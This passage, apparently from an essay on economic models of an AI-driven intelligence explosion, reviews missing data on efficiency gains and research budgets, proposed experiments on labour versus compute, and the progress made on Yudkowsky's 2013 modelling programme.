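The most useful missing measurement is how quickly the best models become cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. Knowing this rate would resolve 45 per cent of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's simulation, against 24 per cent for everything else combined. An explosion occurred in 85 per cent of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

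AI companies could measure the rate by running each new model on the same tasks as its predecessors and recording how much compute it needs to match their results. Outside researchers can do this with open-weight models, but those trail the best closed ones by months.

Cunningham and colleagues also ask for the training compute of models released since 2024, and for estimates of algorithmic progress at several scales. The compute data would narrow the gap between estimates of 1.5-fold and tenfold yearly growth in A. The estimates at several scales would show how much of that growth could continue on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought draws a different conclusion about this than Gundlach and colleagues do from the same results.

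No company publishes how it divides its research budget among people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Without those shares, economists can't settle how fast research effort has grown.

The effect of OpenAI's 100-fold increase could be large or negligible, depending on coding agents' share of research spending. If they accounted for 5 per cent of it during those six months, while everything else kept growing threefold a year, total effort would have grown much faster than before. If A still tripled yearly, the apparent return to research would drop from 1 to 0.73, and the calibration's threshold would rise from 15 to 21 per cent a point. With a share of 0.5 per cent, these figures would hardly change. Companies could publish the percentages without their total budgets, which would reveal less to rivals.

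Nobody outside the companies knows how many recent improvements in AI came from AI. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to report the share of technical advances that AI produced, and how much progress a given amount of money buys from agents, from people and from mixed teams on real training problems. A useful record would list each improvement, its size and who found it. If agents kept finding large improvements as spending rose, that would count against the apple-picking model, in which they soon run out of easy ones. An external reviewer with METR's level of access could check the list without publishing the methods.

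### Experiments on researchers and chips

Staff, chips and software have always grown together, so better records can't fully show what would happen if AI labour grew and the stock of chips didn't. Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that this is why the debate needs experiments. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a company would randomly assign its teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare their progress. This would be the most direct test of whether extra researchers can make up for scarce compute, which Whitfill and Wu couldn't settle with spending data.

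It would also be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in place of people or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The managers' answers would help estimate the relative importance of the two inputs, but they wouldn't help much in estimating σ. The table shows how many times faster research goes under the same production function as before, with equal weights and fixed compute.

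| σ | Twice the labour | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1.0 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 35 |

No manager could reliably tell a 1.3-fold speed-up from a 1.5-fold one. With a hundred times the labour, the predicted speed-ups are far apart, but AI systems are the only researchers whose number a company could increase a hundredfold for a test. The experiment would need to cover several model sizes, since the dispute is partly about whether small experiments are good enough, and last long enough for teams to reorganise around their new resources.

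A different trial would measure the gain in research effort per point, for which the calibration has almost no evidence. A company could randomly assign teams an older or a newer model and keep their staff and chips the same. A one-point difference between the models would be hard to detect, but a five-point difference should be easier. At the threshold of 15 per cent a point, teams with the better model should then get about 2.2 times as much research done. Repeating the trial with each new generation of models would show whether the gain per point is rising.

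Only the leading companies have the models and chips to run this experiment properly, and they would have to withhold their best system from some of their own researchers. University groups could run smaller versions of the experiment on open models. METR's tests of agents on training a small language model are an existing example.

### Models that nobody has built

Economists could do some of the missing work without companies' cooperation. For example, they could model competing firms that each have a feedback loop and whose advances partly leak to rivals. This would help settle whether competition limits a leader's advantage. They could use public data on how long rivals take to catch up to constrain the model.

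Another is a way to measure r when growth isn't steady. The usual division of growth rates assumes that A has been growing at a constant rate, which METR's finding suggests is no longer true at Anthropic. Jones's equation already implies the more general rule:

yearly change in ln(growth rate of A) = λ × (growth rate of R) − β × (growth rate of A)

When growth is steady, the left side is zero and economists can estimate only the ratio of λ to β. If growth in R accelerates, they can estimate the two separately. Suppose A and R had both been growing at 1.1 log points a year, which implies that λ and β are equal, and growth in R then doubled to 2.2. If the left side jumped to 0.55, λ would be 0.5, and if it jumped to 1.1, λ would be 1. The present surge in research effort could therefore allow a separate estimate of λ, which Erdil and colleagues couldn't get from years of smooth growth. Economists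 would need quarterly data and would have to allow for the delay between hiring researchers and seeing results.

Existing models also mostly take automation as given, leaving out managers' decisions about which tasks to hand to AI and how many chips to divert from serving customers to do them. Managers presumably start with the tasks where AI saves the most, so early gains may be a poor guide to later ones. But a company might wait until AI can do several connected tasks, and then automate them all at once. Modelling these decisions would help explain why the return per point is rising, and show whether Tadepalli's assumption of constant elasticities is reasonable. Such a model would need records of which tasks companies have delegated and when.

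Cunningham and colleagues list further extensions, including research taste, better rather than more data, and a combination of their models of narrow capability and growth spurts. The combined model would show whether AI could improve algorithms rapidly and still fail to make the next major breakthrough.

### Yudkowsky's programme after thirteen years

In 2013, Yudkowsky quoted a survey by Anders Sandberg that found "a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur". Such models are no longer scarce, and economists have largely met Yudkowsky's first request, that each side write its position as a curve. The fizzle, the gradual speed-up and the explosion that he described with k now correspond to values of r, starting speeds and bottlenecks in an equation.

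His second request, for a common format, is partly met. Cunningham and colleagues' network of elasticities lets people who disagree about bottlenecks in labour, compute or data identify which number they disagree about. But generation times, improvements that can be found only once, and firms' responses to their rivals are still in separate models.

The third request was for a probability distribution over all the plausible curves, updated on history. Davidson and Houlden's simulation and Tadepalli's both include distributions, but their probabilities come from ranges that the modellers judged reasonable, and the simulations don't automatically give less weight to curves that fit the past badly. Erdil and colleagues tested fitted models of research against later results, and Epoch AI compared growth curves in a similar way, but each of these tests covers only a few curves and a narrow set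 of records. Combining them would mean testing each position's predictions against the same history, from chess engines to language models. Yudkowsky's sharpest test, whether a sceptic's difficulty curve also fits the past, has mostly not been done.

Yudkowsky's main question in 2013, how much more a better mind discovers, has seen the least progress. He looked for evidence in hominid brains and chess programs. Whitfill and Cunningham still name the effect of greater capability on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain relationship in their model. Companies could now compare directly how successive AI systems affect research, which Yudkowsky could not do.
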